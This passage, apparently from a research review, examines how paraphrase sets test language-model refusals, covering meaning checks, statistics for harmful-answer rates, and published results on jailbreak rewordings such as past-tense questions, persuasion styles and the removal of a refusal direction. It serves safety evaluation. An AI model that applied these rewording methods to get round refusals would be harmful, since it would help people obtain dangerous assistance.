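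Highly aligned models tend to refuse to translate or paraphrase a complete harmful request. Testers can write the missing paraphrases by hand or use templates. Neuwinger and colleagues chose templates partly because of these refusals.

Other exclusions can bias a set in a different direction. Karne dropped 38 more requests, mostly because the generator couldn't produce three versions that differed enough. Some requests sound harmful however people word them. A set without those contains only requests that are easy to soften, so wording probably has a larger effect in it than among harmful requests in general.

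### What counts as the same request?

The strictest standard requires a paraphrase to have the same literal meaning as the original request. "How do I get wine out of a carpet?" and "Tell me how to remove wine from a carpet" meet this standard, or come close enough. Many natural rewordings don't, such as "A character in my story spills wine on a carpet, so how would she get it out?", although the person asking may want the same help.

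A tester who accepts the story version as a paraphrase is assuming that it has the same intent as the original request. Intent is harder to check because it isn't in the text. A novelist and someone trying to clean a stained carpet could send identical words.

Another test is whether an answer to one request would be equally useful to a person who had asked the other. Karne told the judges to apply this test in both directions and to require the same targets, quantities, methods and constraints. Both directions matter because advice on getting wine out of a wool carpet would also help many people who asked about carpets in general, but general advice could ruin the wool.

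These standards sometimes give different results. Karne's blunt versions may state that an act is illegal where the original request doesn't, which changes the literal meaning even though the same answer would serve both requests. For refusal tests, the best standard is generally whether the same answer would be useful for both, because the harm depends on what the user receives. This standard also fits with judging every answer against the base request, as Xie and colleagues did for all 20 mutations.

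### Checking that the meaning survived

Xie and colleagues describe how they made the mutations but do not mention checking that the rewritten prompts kept the original request. Later researchers can use several methods to check this, but each misses some changes of meaning.

The cheapest uses embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, *u* or *v*, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum:

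cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The tester picks a threshold and rejects any rewording that falls below it.

A small edit can reverse the meaning of a request, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a working system that used embeddings to catch rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The system flagged rewrites that scored below 0.60 for similarity to the original. It caught none of the 56 meaning-breaking edits Frias tested, the lowest of which scored 0.832. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96.

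Moving the threshold would not have helped much, because 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the same range as the bad ones. Even a threshold tuned on the test data got only 58% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on good and bad rewrites), compared with 50% for guessing. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes the weakness to measuring similarity mainly by topic. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists the small edits that matter most: moving a modifier to another noun, swapping who does what to whom, and changing what a negation applies to. The risk for harmful requests is that a question about preventing a crime can look almost identical to one about committing it.

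Embeddings still have some use. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had as many words in common with the original, the two best embedding models ranked the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of pairs. The test sets were small, one person labeled them, and they contained ordinary instructions rather than harmful requests.

Entailment is a more direct test of meaning. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "She wants to clean a wool carpet" entails "she wants to clean a carpet", but the second doesn't entail the first. A program that checks both directions should detect when a rewording adds or drops a detail. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses such a check to reject rewrites of a model's answers that depart from the original meaning. Requests are harder to check this way because a question or a command is neither true nor false,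 so the tester may first have to turn it into a statement about what the user wants.

Frias also tried an entailment model. On the first set of texts, it ranked a faithful rewrite above one that changed the meaning 83% of the time. On texts from a separate writing session, it did so 53% of the time, which is close to chance, though the sample was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from 36% to 71%. A check that works on the tester's own examples may therefore fail on someone else's.

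A general-purpose language model can judge versions of a request by written criteria, such as whether an answer to either request would satisfy the other. But it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the versions, especially if they are the same model. In Karne's study, Claude Opus 5 wrote most of the versions and was one of the two judges. The other judge, Claude Sonnet 5, came from the same company. Seven sets of versions that the judges had accepted later failed a blind ranking, and Karne threw them out. Judges can also refuse to grade. When Xie and colleagues asked language models to grade answers to harmful requests, some declined because the request was unsafe.

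Human reviewers rarely read more than a sample. Two annotators looked at 100 of Karne's sets of three versions. One judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% of the sets, and the other in 100%. But they answered a looser question than the model judges did. They judged whether the versions had the same target and sought the same kind of help, and their instructions didn't mention quantities, methods or constraints. They put all three versions in the intended order only 38% and 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Most of their errors came from mixing up the direct and blunt versions.

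Li and colleagues combined several of these safeguards. A Google model wrote one paraphrase of each of their 285 prompts. Two judges from other developers, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then compared each paraphrase with the original without seeing each other's verdicts. Each judge had to confirm that the meaning was the same, that the paraphrase kept the constraints of the task, that the English was natural, and that the wording had really changed. If either judge objected on any point, the researchers dropped the paraphrase rather than repairing it. This left 262 paraphrases, or 92%. The researchers read 50 of them and found no changes of meaning.

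A second judge helps more when its mistakes differ from the first judge's. Suppose each wrongly accepts 10% of bad paraphrases. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept only 1%, but if they always make the same mistakes, the pair still accepts 10%. Reading 50 paraphrases gives some reassurance, because if 6% of the accepted paraphrases had been bad, a random sample of that size would have contained no bad ones only about 5% of the time. There could still be perhaps a dozen bad ones among the 262.

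Dropping failed versions leaves fewer items, but rewriting them gives the judges more chances to accept a bad one. Karne had failed versions rewritten, up to a limit, and 242 of the 647 requests needed more than one attempt. If a request can't be softened without changing its meaning, and the judges wrongly accept 5% of bad versions, there is a 19% chance that they will accept a bad version within four independent attempts.

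Li and colleagues' prompts are harmless, so their method would need some changes for refusal testing. The tester would have to find two judges willing to read harmful requests, and should probably add a criterion for whether the same answer would be useful for both the original request and its paraphrase.

### When a reworded request becomes milder

Intent drift happens when rewording a request makes it less harmful and the model answers for that reason. It is common in rewrites meant to sound less harmful. *HarmTransform* (Zhu, 2025) used a model to judge 100 such rewrites, each made in a single step, and found that only 77 had kept the harmful intent.

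Drift can raise or lower the measured success rate, depending on how the answers are judged. Suppose a tester sends those 100 prompts to a model, which answers all 23 of the drifted ones and 7 of the other 77. Counting every answer as a success gives a rate of 30%. Judging the answers against the base requests counts only 7 successes out of 100 prompts, or 7%. The correct rate is 9%, because the model answered 7 of the 77 prompts that kept their intent. Judging against the base requests avoids the larger error, but the tester still has to remove the drifted prompts to get the correct rate.

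In Karne's tests, Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests in their blunt versions, 71 in their direct versions and 340 in their indirect versions. Drift toward milder requests, which the model would be right to answer, can't explain most of this increase. Karne took the 344 requests that Gemma had refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one, and had two automated graders compare the answers with the original requests. Both graders found at least one harmful answer for 297 of these requests (86%). Two people who saw the original requests rated 198 of 198 and 194 of 200 answers as harmful.

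One could still argue that Gemma had less reason to refuse the indirect versions. People with innocent purposes rarely say they want to break the law, but they do ask indirect questions, so indirect wording is weaker evidence of bad intent even when the same answer would serve both versions. Part of the gap in refusals between blunt and indirect wording is therefore reasonable for a model trained to judge the user's intent. But if developers train a model to judge the harm in its own answer, as OpenAI does with safe-completion training, a harmful answer is a failure however the user asked.

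Karne's indirect versions could also use a hypothetical or a pretext, which *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* excludes from ordinary rewording. The rise from 12 to 340 therefore shows how much indirectness can matter. Plain paraphrasing would probably have a smaller effect.

### Adding harmless look-alikes

To test for over-refusal, a paraphrase set needs harmless requests in the same styles as the harmful ones, since a model might refuse anything written in slang. Xie and colleagues included none and recommend a separate test for over-refusal. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) includes both harmful and harmless requests and applies the same seven kinds of rewriting to each, so the form alone doesn't indicate whether a model should refuse.

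Templates make it easy to write harmless requests that closely match harmful ones, because the tester can put harmless words into the same placeholders. The close wording makes the comparison fairer but the labels less reliable. Neuwinger and colleagues built requests this way and asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers to check a sample in 11 languages. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They often rejected a "harmless" label because a softened or fictional version of a request still seemed harmful. A model that shared their views could refuse about a third of the requests labeled harmless and appear to over-refuse, even though the experts would consider those refusals correct.

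For some of these prompts, a good answer would help the user but leave out certain details. Neuwinger and colleagues put these prompts in a separate group and measure over-refusal only on requests that a model can safely answer in full.

### Freezing and documenting the set

Li and colleagues froze their set before the evaluation and never used the models' responses to choose items. If a tester removed paraphrases because the model refused them, the success rate would rise even though the model hadn't changed.

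Readers also need to know which requests the tester discarded. Karne published the instructions for the generator and judges, along with the number of requests lost at each stage and the reasons. Readers could not otherwise have known that the set had too few biological requests. The version of each model matters too, because a newer generator may refuse different requests.

If developers will train on part of the set, all versions of a base request have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise a model could be trained on one paraphrase of a request and tested on another, and its score would partly reflect memory. Neuwinger and colleagues divide their data by original request for this reason.

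Public sets carry the same risk, and Xie and colleagues suggest adding a private portion to theirs. But outsiders can't check private paraphrases for drift and would have to trust the tester's checks.

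## What numbers can a paraphrase set yield, and what have they shown?

After a model answers a frozen paraphrase set and a judge grades the answers, the tester has a grid of verdicts, with a row for each base request and a column for each wording. The tester can reduce this grid to a single number in several ways. In the studies so far, ordinary rewording has usually changed the average rate of harmful answers by a few percentage points, but picking the worst wording of each request has raised the rate by as much as 50 points.

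### Turning the verdicts into rates

Suppose a set has *N* base requests, and the family of request *i* contains *m*ᵢ prompts. Let *y*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the judge finds the answer to wording *j* of request *i* harmful, and 0 otherwise. The simplest statistic is the share of all prompts that got a harmful answer:

mean rate over prompts = (Σᵢ Σⱼ *y*ᵢⱼ) / (Σᵢ *m*ᵢ)

This gives more weight to larger families, and families often differ in size because testers discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. To give every base request the same weight, the tester can work out a rate for each family and then average those:

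mean of family rates = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *r*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ = (1/*m*ᵢ) Σⱼ *y*ᵢⱼ

If a model answers 10 of 20 wordings of request 1 and none of 5 wordings of request 2, it answers 40% of all prompts, but the average of the two requests' rates (50% and 0%) is 25%. The second figure is usually more sensible, since request 1 has more paraphrases only because it was easier to reword.

When every family contains the same styles, such as a slang version and a misspelled version, the tester can also ask which style works best across all the requests:

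worst-style rate = maxⱼ (1/*N*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢⱼ

This is the success rate of somebody who knows the most effective style and uses it every time. The any-success rate instead allows a different style for each request, so it can't be lower:

any-success rate = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *y*ᵢⱼ

To find out how much the wording matters, the tester can measure disagreement within each family. If *h*ᵢ of the *m*ᵢ prompts got harmful answers, the chance that two different prompts picked at random from the family got different verdicts is:

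*d*ᵢ = 2*h*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ) / (*m*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ − 1))

Like IBM's natural robustness metric, the average of *d*ᵢ over all families measures only consistency, not safety.

The imaginary models A and B from the earlier example show how these numbers differ. Each received four requests in five wordings. A failed on one wording of every request, and B failed on all five wordings of request 1. Suppose the wordings are five styles, and A's weak style is different for each request:

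| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rate over prompts | 20% | 25% |
| Mean of family rates | 20% | 25% |
| Worst-style rate | 25% | 25% |
| Any-success rate | 100% | 25% |
| Average disagreement within a family | 40% | 0% |

If A always failed on the slang version instead, its worst-style rate would be 100%, and its other numbers would stay the same.

All these formulas use one answer per prompt, although the model might answer differently next time. A more basic quantity is the probability of harm for each prompt:

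*p*ᵢⱼ = the probability that a random answer to wording *j* of request *i* is harmful

The tester can estimate *p*ᵢⱼ by collecting many answers to the same prompt, and then substitute it for *y*ᵢⱼ in the rate formulas. The average *p*ᵢⱼ is the rate a user could expect from a single try with a random prompt from the set. The highest *p*ᵢⱼ in a family is the probability that the worst wording works on any given try.

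### Why 20 paraphrases are not 20 independent observations

Paraphrases of one request share a topic, and a model that has learned to refuse that topic will tend to refuse all of them. Twenty paraphrases of a single request therefore provide less evidence about how a model responds to harmful requests in general than 20 different requests do.

Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if verdicts within a family are no more alike than verdicts from different families, and 1 if all the prompts in a family always get the same verdict. With *m* prompts in each family, a set of *n* prompts is worth about this many independent ones:

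effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With 100 requests in 20 wordings each and ρ = 0.5, the 2,000 prompts provide only about as much information as 190 independent ones. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average, is about 3.2 times as large as the usual formula gives. Collecting several answers to the same prompt creates the same problem. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analyzing language model tests, standard errors that account for such repetition can be more than three times as large as those researchers typically report.

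A model's failures can cluster strongly on a minority of prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues used their templates to turn each of 500 harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, a public collection of safety prompts, into roughly 600 variants by changing the language, the wording and the harmful details. Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to about 0.3% of the translated variants. If those failures had been independent, about 80% of the original prompts would have had at least one variant that drew a harmful answer, but only 18% did.

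Clustering also matters when a test finds no failures. A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent draws can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the earlier bound of about 1% for 300 independent draws.

Suppose a model refuses all five paraphrases of each of 100 requests. Treating the 500 prompts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate at which the model complies. But if paraphrases of the same request always get the same verdict, the tester has only 100 independent observations, and the bound is 3%. For most real sets, the right figure would lie between the two.

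The bound also applies only to the distribution the draws came from. If 300 answers to one prompt are all harmless, the chance of a harmful answer to that prompt at that temperature is probably below 1%, but the slang version of the same request could be much riskier. A bound from a hand-picked benchmark also doesn't apply to the requests real users send, because its prompts aren't a random sample of those requests.

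### Average effects in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues also compared wordings directly. In each of the 44 languages, every original prompt had a main template and two paraphrases of it, each filled with about five sets of harmful details. The researchers collected one greedy answer per prompt from each of seven leading open models, and another model judged the answers. Here are the results for five of the seven, as shares of prompts that got a harmful answer:

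| Model | Main wording | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 11.7% | 15.4% |

The paraphrases had a higher average rate for all seven models. For Olmo this held in 43 of the 44 languages, and for Apertus in all 44. But the languages are not independent tests either, because they all use translations of the same 500 prompts.

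The researchers also counted how often the paraphrases or the main wording had the higher rate for the same original in the same language. For Olmo, the paraphrases were higher in 4,554 comparisons and the main wording in 2,603. These counts are weaker evidence than they look because there were two paraphrases for every main template. If failures were rare and scattered at random, the paraphrases would come out ahead about twice as often even if they were no more effective. This imbalance doesn't bias the averages.

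When Neuwinger and colleagues ran the same comparison on 200 HarmBench requests in 60 languages, paraphrasing did not consistently raise the rate. In English, it lowered the rate for five of the seven models, and for Apertus-70B it did so in nearly every language. The researchers think the results differ from those on WildGuardMix because of the original prompts. A HarmBench prompt is a single direct request, so a paraphrase mostly restates it, while WildGuardMix prompts surround the request with adversarial framing, which a paraphrase can change. If so, HarmBench is the better test of plain paraphrasing, which on average didn't make these models less safe.

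Changing the language often had a larger effect than paraphrasing. Olmo gave harmful answers to 4.1% of the English WildGuardMix variants and 10.7% of those in other languages. Llama's rate was higher in English (11.9%) than in other languages (5.6%), so a developer can't assume English is a model's safest language.

The any-success rates from this experiment are far higher than the averages. Olmo refused nearly all of the original English prompts, but for 93% of the refused prompts, it gave a harmful answer to at least one of the roughly 600 variants. Neuwinger and colleagues stress that this figure is cumulative over many attempts. It also combines the effects of language, wording and harmful details, so it is weak evidence about the effect of paraphrasing alone.

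### The worst of 20 styles

SORRY-Bench's 20 rewritten versions of each request make it possible to compare an average with a worst case. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran all 20 styles on 17 systems. Nine of these were separate models, and the other eight were four sizes of Qwen3, each with its "thinking" mode (in which it reasons in writing before it answers) on and off. The table shows the share of requests that five of the models fulfilled, according to SORRY-Bench's own judge:

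| Model | Plain wording | Average of 20 styles | Average of 6 writing styles | Worst style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 13.4% | 19.3% | 26.1% (slang) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 57.6% (logical appeal) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 21.0% | 23.6% | 58.5% (logical appeal) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.6% | 44.4% | 39.0% | 94.4% (misrepresentation) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1% | 32.8% | 24.1% | 91.5% (misrepresentation) |

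Rewriting made Opus slightly safer on average over all 20 styles, but that average combines rates of 47.9% for the persuasion styles, 0.8% for ciphers and 7.1% for translations. The cipher figure is not good evidence of refusal, because the researchers' software decoded every answer to a cipher prompt before passing it to the judge. If a model answered a Morse code request in ordinary English, the decoder turned the answer into nonsense and the judge counted the request as unfulfilled.

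The six writing styles are the closest to strict paraphrases, although one of them is role play. They raised the rate by only 0.4 to 2.3 points for the three commercial models, compared with 5 to 11 points for the small open ones. The smallest of these differences may not be real. Latif and colleagues warn that the plain-wording results may come from slightly different settings. They also ran one small Olmo model twice with the same greedy settings, and it gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of plain SORRY-Bench requests in one run and 3.9% in the other.

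For Claude, Llama and Qwen, the worst style was a form of persuasion, so these figures are not evidence that ordinary rewording is dangerous.

A worst-style rate also tends to be too high because the tester picks the largest of several uncertain numbers. If GPT-5.5's true rate were 17% in every style, the highest of 20 independent measurements, each on 440 requests, would be around 20%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the model's 26.1% rate for slang, but it may explain part of the increase.

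Some models have worst-style rates so close to 100% that the metric can no longer distinguish between them. Turning on thinking raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 37.1% to 58.6% on plain requests, but only from 92.6% to 98.0% for the worst style.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. When Latif and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the answers to the plain requests instead, the rate fell from 23.2% to 5.5% for Opus and from 17.0% to 3.4% for GPT-5.5. Comparisons between styles are therefore more informative than the rates themselves, as long as the same judge grades every style.

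### Estimating the probability of harm for each prompt

A single answer can't distinguish a prompt that the model refuses 60% of the time from one it refuses 99% of the time, as Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, point out. They collect several answers to each prompt and use Bayesian statistics to work out which refusal probabilities are plausible. If the model refuses *r* times out of *n*, the plausible values follow a beta distribution:

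refusal probability ~ Beta(α + *r*, β + *n* − *r*)

The numbers α and β describe what the tester assumed before seeing any answers. Setting both to 1 treats every refusal probability as equally likely. With that assumption, a tester who saw 20 refusals out of 20 would be 95% sure that the model refuses the prompt at least 87% of the time.

The tester can then draw thousands of plausible values for every prompt and calculate a summary from each draw, such as the average, the lowest refusal probability or the number of prompts above some threshold. This gives a range for the summary as well as a best estimate.

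Kher and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4o mini and the 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests. The model refused most of the requests more than 95% of the time, but there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time. A single run could show that the model failed on that request, but not how often it would fail. The researchers infer that an attacker would get a harmful answer on almost every attempt with that request. But they measured refusals, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless or harmless.

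The method can also choose which prompt to sample next by picking the one where another answer would reduce the uncertainty most. On JailbreakBench, this needed 54% to 84% fewer answers than sampling all prompts equally when the threshold was a refusal rate of 80% or lower, but it saved nothing at 95%. Although the procedure responds to the model's answers, it measures the success rates of fixed prompts rather than trying to raise them, so it isn't an adaptive attack.

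### Harmful answers behind a refusal

Kapoor and colleagues estimated the probability of harm without drawing random answers. Their measure, harmful reachability or *H*(*x*), is the combined probability of the harmful continuations they followed. In their main setup, they followed at most the two most likely next tokens at every step for eight steps, which gives up to 256 openings. Another model labeled each opening harmful or safe.

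On plain JailbreakBench requests, harmful reachability was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for both sizes of Qwen2.5 and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. A test that used only greedy decoding would have rated all four models equally safe, because none of them gave a harmful answer with it.

To check the measure, Kapoor and colleagues put 30 of the requests into their 18 jailbreak templates, sampled 100 answers to each of the 540 resulting prompts, and had a separate classifier judge the answers. Prompts with higher harmful reachability tended to get harmful answers more often, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 (1 would mean identical rankings). Choosing the template with the highest reachability for each request gave a success rate 2.6 to 7.4 times that of a random template.

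These results suggest that the measure is useful for ranking prompts, but 0.211 estimates the probability of a harmful opening, not the chance that a Mistral user gets harmful help. Eight tokens is only a few words, enough to show that a model has started to comply but rarely enough to contain anything dangerous. The tree also leaves out every token beyond the two most likely at each step. If those two always covered 99% of the probability, the openings in the tree would have a combined probability of at least 0.99⁸, or about 92%, but at many steps they cover less. The missing openings could be harmful too, so if the labels are right, the true probability of a harmful opening is at least as high as the estimate.

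### Measuring very rare failures

Angell and colleagues judged complete answers, so they could look for harm that appears only once in thousands of tries. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of StrongREJECT requests under greedy decoding, but 74.0% of requests got at least one harmful answer when the model's answers were randomly sampled 10,000 times per request. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Microsoft's Phi-4, and from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model.

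The experiment took about three million answers per model using only the plain wording of each request. Doing the same with 25 paraphrases of each request would take nearly 80 million.

Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They made an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, sampled from the copy, and corrected for the alteration. If *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of writing answer *x*, *q*(*x*) is the altered copy's probability, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the estimate from *k* answers is:

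estimated probability of harm = (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered copy does so half the time. There is about a 90% chance that 1,000 answers from the original will include no harmful ones, while 1,000 answers from the copy will include about 500. If each of those 500 is 5,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original, each counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer. The estimated rate for the original is then (500 × 1/5,000)/1,000, or one in 10,000.

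To make the altered copy, the researchers found a direction associated with refusal by comparing the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, then partly removed that direction while the model was writing. An altered copy that differs too much from the original produces unreliable estimates, so they also blended the two models, or let the original take over after the first few tokens, and searched for the combination that worked best.

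The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimates far below one in 10,000 are harder to trust, because 10,000 samples are too few to check them. The estimate can also be much too low if the altered copy rarely writes the kinds of harmful answer that the original would give. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model such as GPT-5.5.

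### The worst of 25 ordinary rewrites

Angell and colleagues could test paraphrases because they had a way to estimate the probability with less computation. They asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, for 25 rewrites of each StrongREJECT request. Grok-3 refused to rewrite four requests about biological threats, which left 309. The prompt did not ask it to make the requests more likely to succeed.

Some rewrites changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request rose from one in 5,000 to 45%.

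The researchers then took 100 of the requests and sampled 100 new answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimated risk. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer:

| Model | Original wording | Worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The researchers chose the rewrites before drawing these answers, so lucky draws in the final test can't explain the increase. But an attacker with 100 attempts couldn't expect to do as well. To find the worst rewrite, the researchers used importance sampling on all 25, with access to the model's weights. An attacker without that information would have to spread the attempts across the rewrites or guess which one was worst.

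The comparison also sets one original wording against the best of 25 alternatives, which would usually do better even if the original was no safer than a typical rewrite. The results show that testing one wording can badly underestimate the risk from the others, but not that rewriting a request makes a harmful answer more likely on average.

Some of the increase could come from rewrites that made the request milder. Angell and colleagues describe the paraphrases as generally equivalent in meaning, but in one published example, about disputing a card payment, the rewrite leaves out the user's admission that they want to trick a shop. They don't report how many of the worst rewrites had changed in this way.

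### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer would like to know how a model will handle prompts that aren't in the test. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts will have a probability of harm above some threshold τ. If *F*(τ) is the share of tested prompts whose probability is at or below τ, the forecast is:

chance of at least one prompt above τ = 1 − *F*(τ)^*n*

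Suppose 1% of the tested prompts have more than a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer. Among 100 new prompts from the same source, the chance that at least one is this risky is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Among 500, it is over 99%.

To test the forecast, the researchers pooled all 7,725 rewrites, estimated *F* from a random 30%, and predicted the worst risk among the remaining 70%. The predictions were close to the actual results. However, a random split puts versions of almost every request in both groups, so the experiment shows that the method can forecast the risk from new wordings of familiar requests. Holding out whole families would be a harder test.

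The forecast also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, which fails when someone deliberately looks for risky wordings. If no tested prompt exceeds the threshold, the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts, because the formula takes *F* directly from the test results. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maximums, has methods for extrapolating beyond the largest value in a sample, but Angell and colleagues did not rely on them here.

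### Why small average effects and large worst-case effects can coexist

Llama's answers to the request about spreading prejudice show how both can be true. The worst of the request's 25 rewrites had a 28% probability of producing a harmful answer. If the other 24 had a probability near zero, the average over all 25 would be about 1%. A user who tried one rewrite at random once would then almost always get a harmless answer, but a user who tried the worst rewrite 20 times would almost certainly get a harmful one.

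Paraphrasing a request can either raise or lower the probability of a harmful answer. When a set contains paraphrases of both kinds, their effects partly cancel out in the average, but the worst-case rate reflects only the increases.

If every family has *m* prompts and the mean rate is *r*, the any-success rate lies between *r* and the smaller of *m* × *r* and 100%. It equals *r* when the model answers every wording of some requests and no wording of the others, as model B does. It reaches *m* × *r* when the model answers at most one wording of each request, as model A does. With 25 paraphrases per request and a mean rate of 4%, the any-success rate could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 100%.

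## When does a paraphrase test become an attack?

A tester can reach a high any-success rate by sending a fixed set of rewordings and checking whether any worked, or by rewording a request until the model answers it. Two studies each report both kinds of result for one rewriting method, so they show how much the extra effort adds. In one study, researchers put harmful requests into the past tense, and in the other they replaced the alarming words. In both, most of the rise in harmful answers came from a single rewrite, before any retries or feedback.

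### Putting requests into the past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to reword each of the 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests as a question about the past. They sent the question to the model under test, and GPT-4 judged the answer against the original request. They made up to 20 attempts per request, each with a new rewording and a newly sampled answer, and counted the request as a success if at least one answer was judged harmful. GPT-3.5 Turbo never received the answers, so later rewordings could not build on earlier ones.

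GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests. The rate was 57% with one past-tense rewording per request and 88% with up to 20 rewordings. The table shows the share of base requests that succeeded for five of the eight models in the main experiment. R2D2's developers had trained it to resist an automated attack.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense, up to 20 attempts | Future tense, up to 20 attempts |
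|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The past-tense rate depends a good deal on the judge. For GPT-4o, it was 65% with Llama-3-70B as the judge and 73% with phrase matching. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 53% with GPT-4 as the judge and 25% with Llama. Under all three judges, both models' rates were still much higher than for the direct requests.

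The future-tense column is a control. Both rewritings presumably turn commands into questions, so if that change alone were enough to get an answer, the two tenses should succeed about equally often. Their success rates were nearly equal for R2D2, but for Claude 3.5 Sonnet the past tense was about ten times as successful. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may have included more harmful requests about the future than about the past, or that models treat questions about history as more innocent. Readers can't check how closely the two rewritings matched, because the paper's appendix prints the past-tense instructions under the future-tense heading, probably by mistake.

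### How much did the retries add?

The direct requests apparently got only one attempt each, so comparing 1% with 88% mixes the effects of changing the tense and of trying 20 times. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent the same 100 requests to GPT-4o in their plain wording, using a different judge. The share that succeeded at least once was 7% within five attempts and 11% within 80, so repetition alone can't explain much of the 88%. Repetition had a much larger effect on Vicuna, an early open model, whose rate rose from 58% to 98%.

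Retries of the past-tense version added 31 points for GPT-4o, which is less than one might expect. If every request had the same 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be:

1 − (1 − 0.57)²⁰ ≈ 0.99999995

Twelve of the 100 requests failed on all 20 attempts. If every request had had the same 57% chance of success on each attempt, the any-success rate would have passed 88% by the third attempt, and all 100 would almost certainly have succeeded by the twentieth. The 57% must therefore be an average over requests that differ widely, some of which nearly always worked and some of which almost never did. Luo and Han's figures for plain requests have the same pattern. Their success rate rose from 7% after five attempts to only 11% after 80, whereas an equal chance for every request would have raised it to about 69%.

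The topic explains some of the variation. For most models, rewriting requests in the past tense worked almost every time for hacking, fraud and economic harm, and less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the last three kinds of request contain more telltale words, which a model can recognize in any tense.

Rewording requests in the past tense also worked better for general knowledge than for a specific piece of writing, partly because it changes the meaning of some requests more than others. An account of how people did something in the past may serve a person who wants to do it now, but an account of how people wrote propaganda is not a piece of propaganda. If a paraphrase should be a request that the same answer would serve, some of the past-tense versions are close to paraphrases and others are not.

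Judging every answer against the base request doesn't always catch this problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, whose any-success rates were 84% and 78% with GPT-4 as the judge. When they read the answers, they found many that would be less useful to an attacker, such as general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself.

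### A probe of what safety training covers

Andriushchenko and Flammarion call their past-tense method an attack, and in places they treat it as one. To compare it with an earlier attack, they allowed 100 attempts on each of 50 AdvBench requests, and it succeeded on all 50 against GPT-4o. But they left out well-known tricks that they expected to raise the success rate, because they mainly wanted to expose a gap in refusal training. Developers can't train a model on every wording of a harmful request, so they depend on the model to generalize from examples. Earlier research had found that refusal training carries over from English to other languages, but the past-tense results show that it can fail on what looks like a much smaller change.

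If the weakness comes from a gap in the training data, filling the gap should remove it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They mixed in varying amounts of ordinary conversation so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. Then they tested it on the other 50 requests and measured over-refusal on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless ones.

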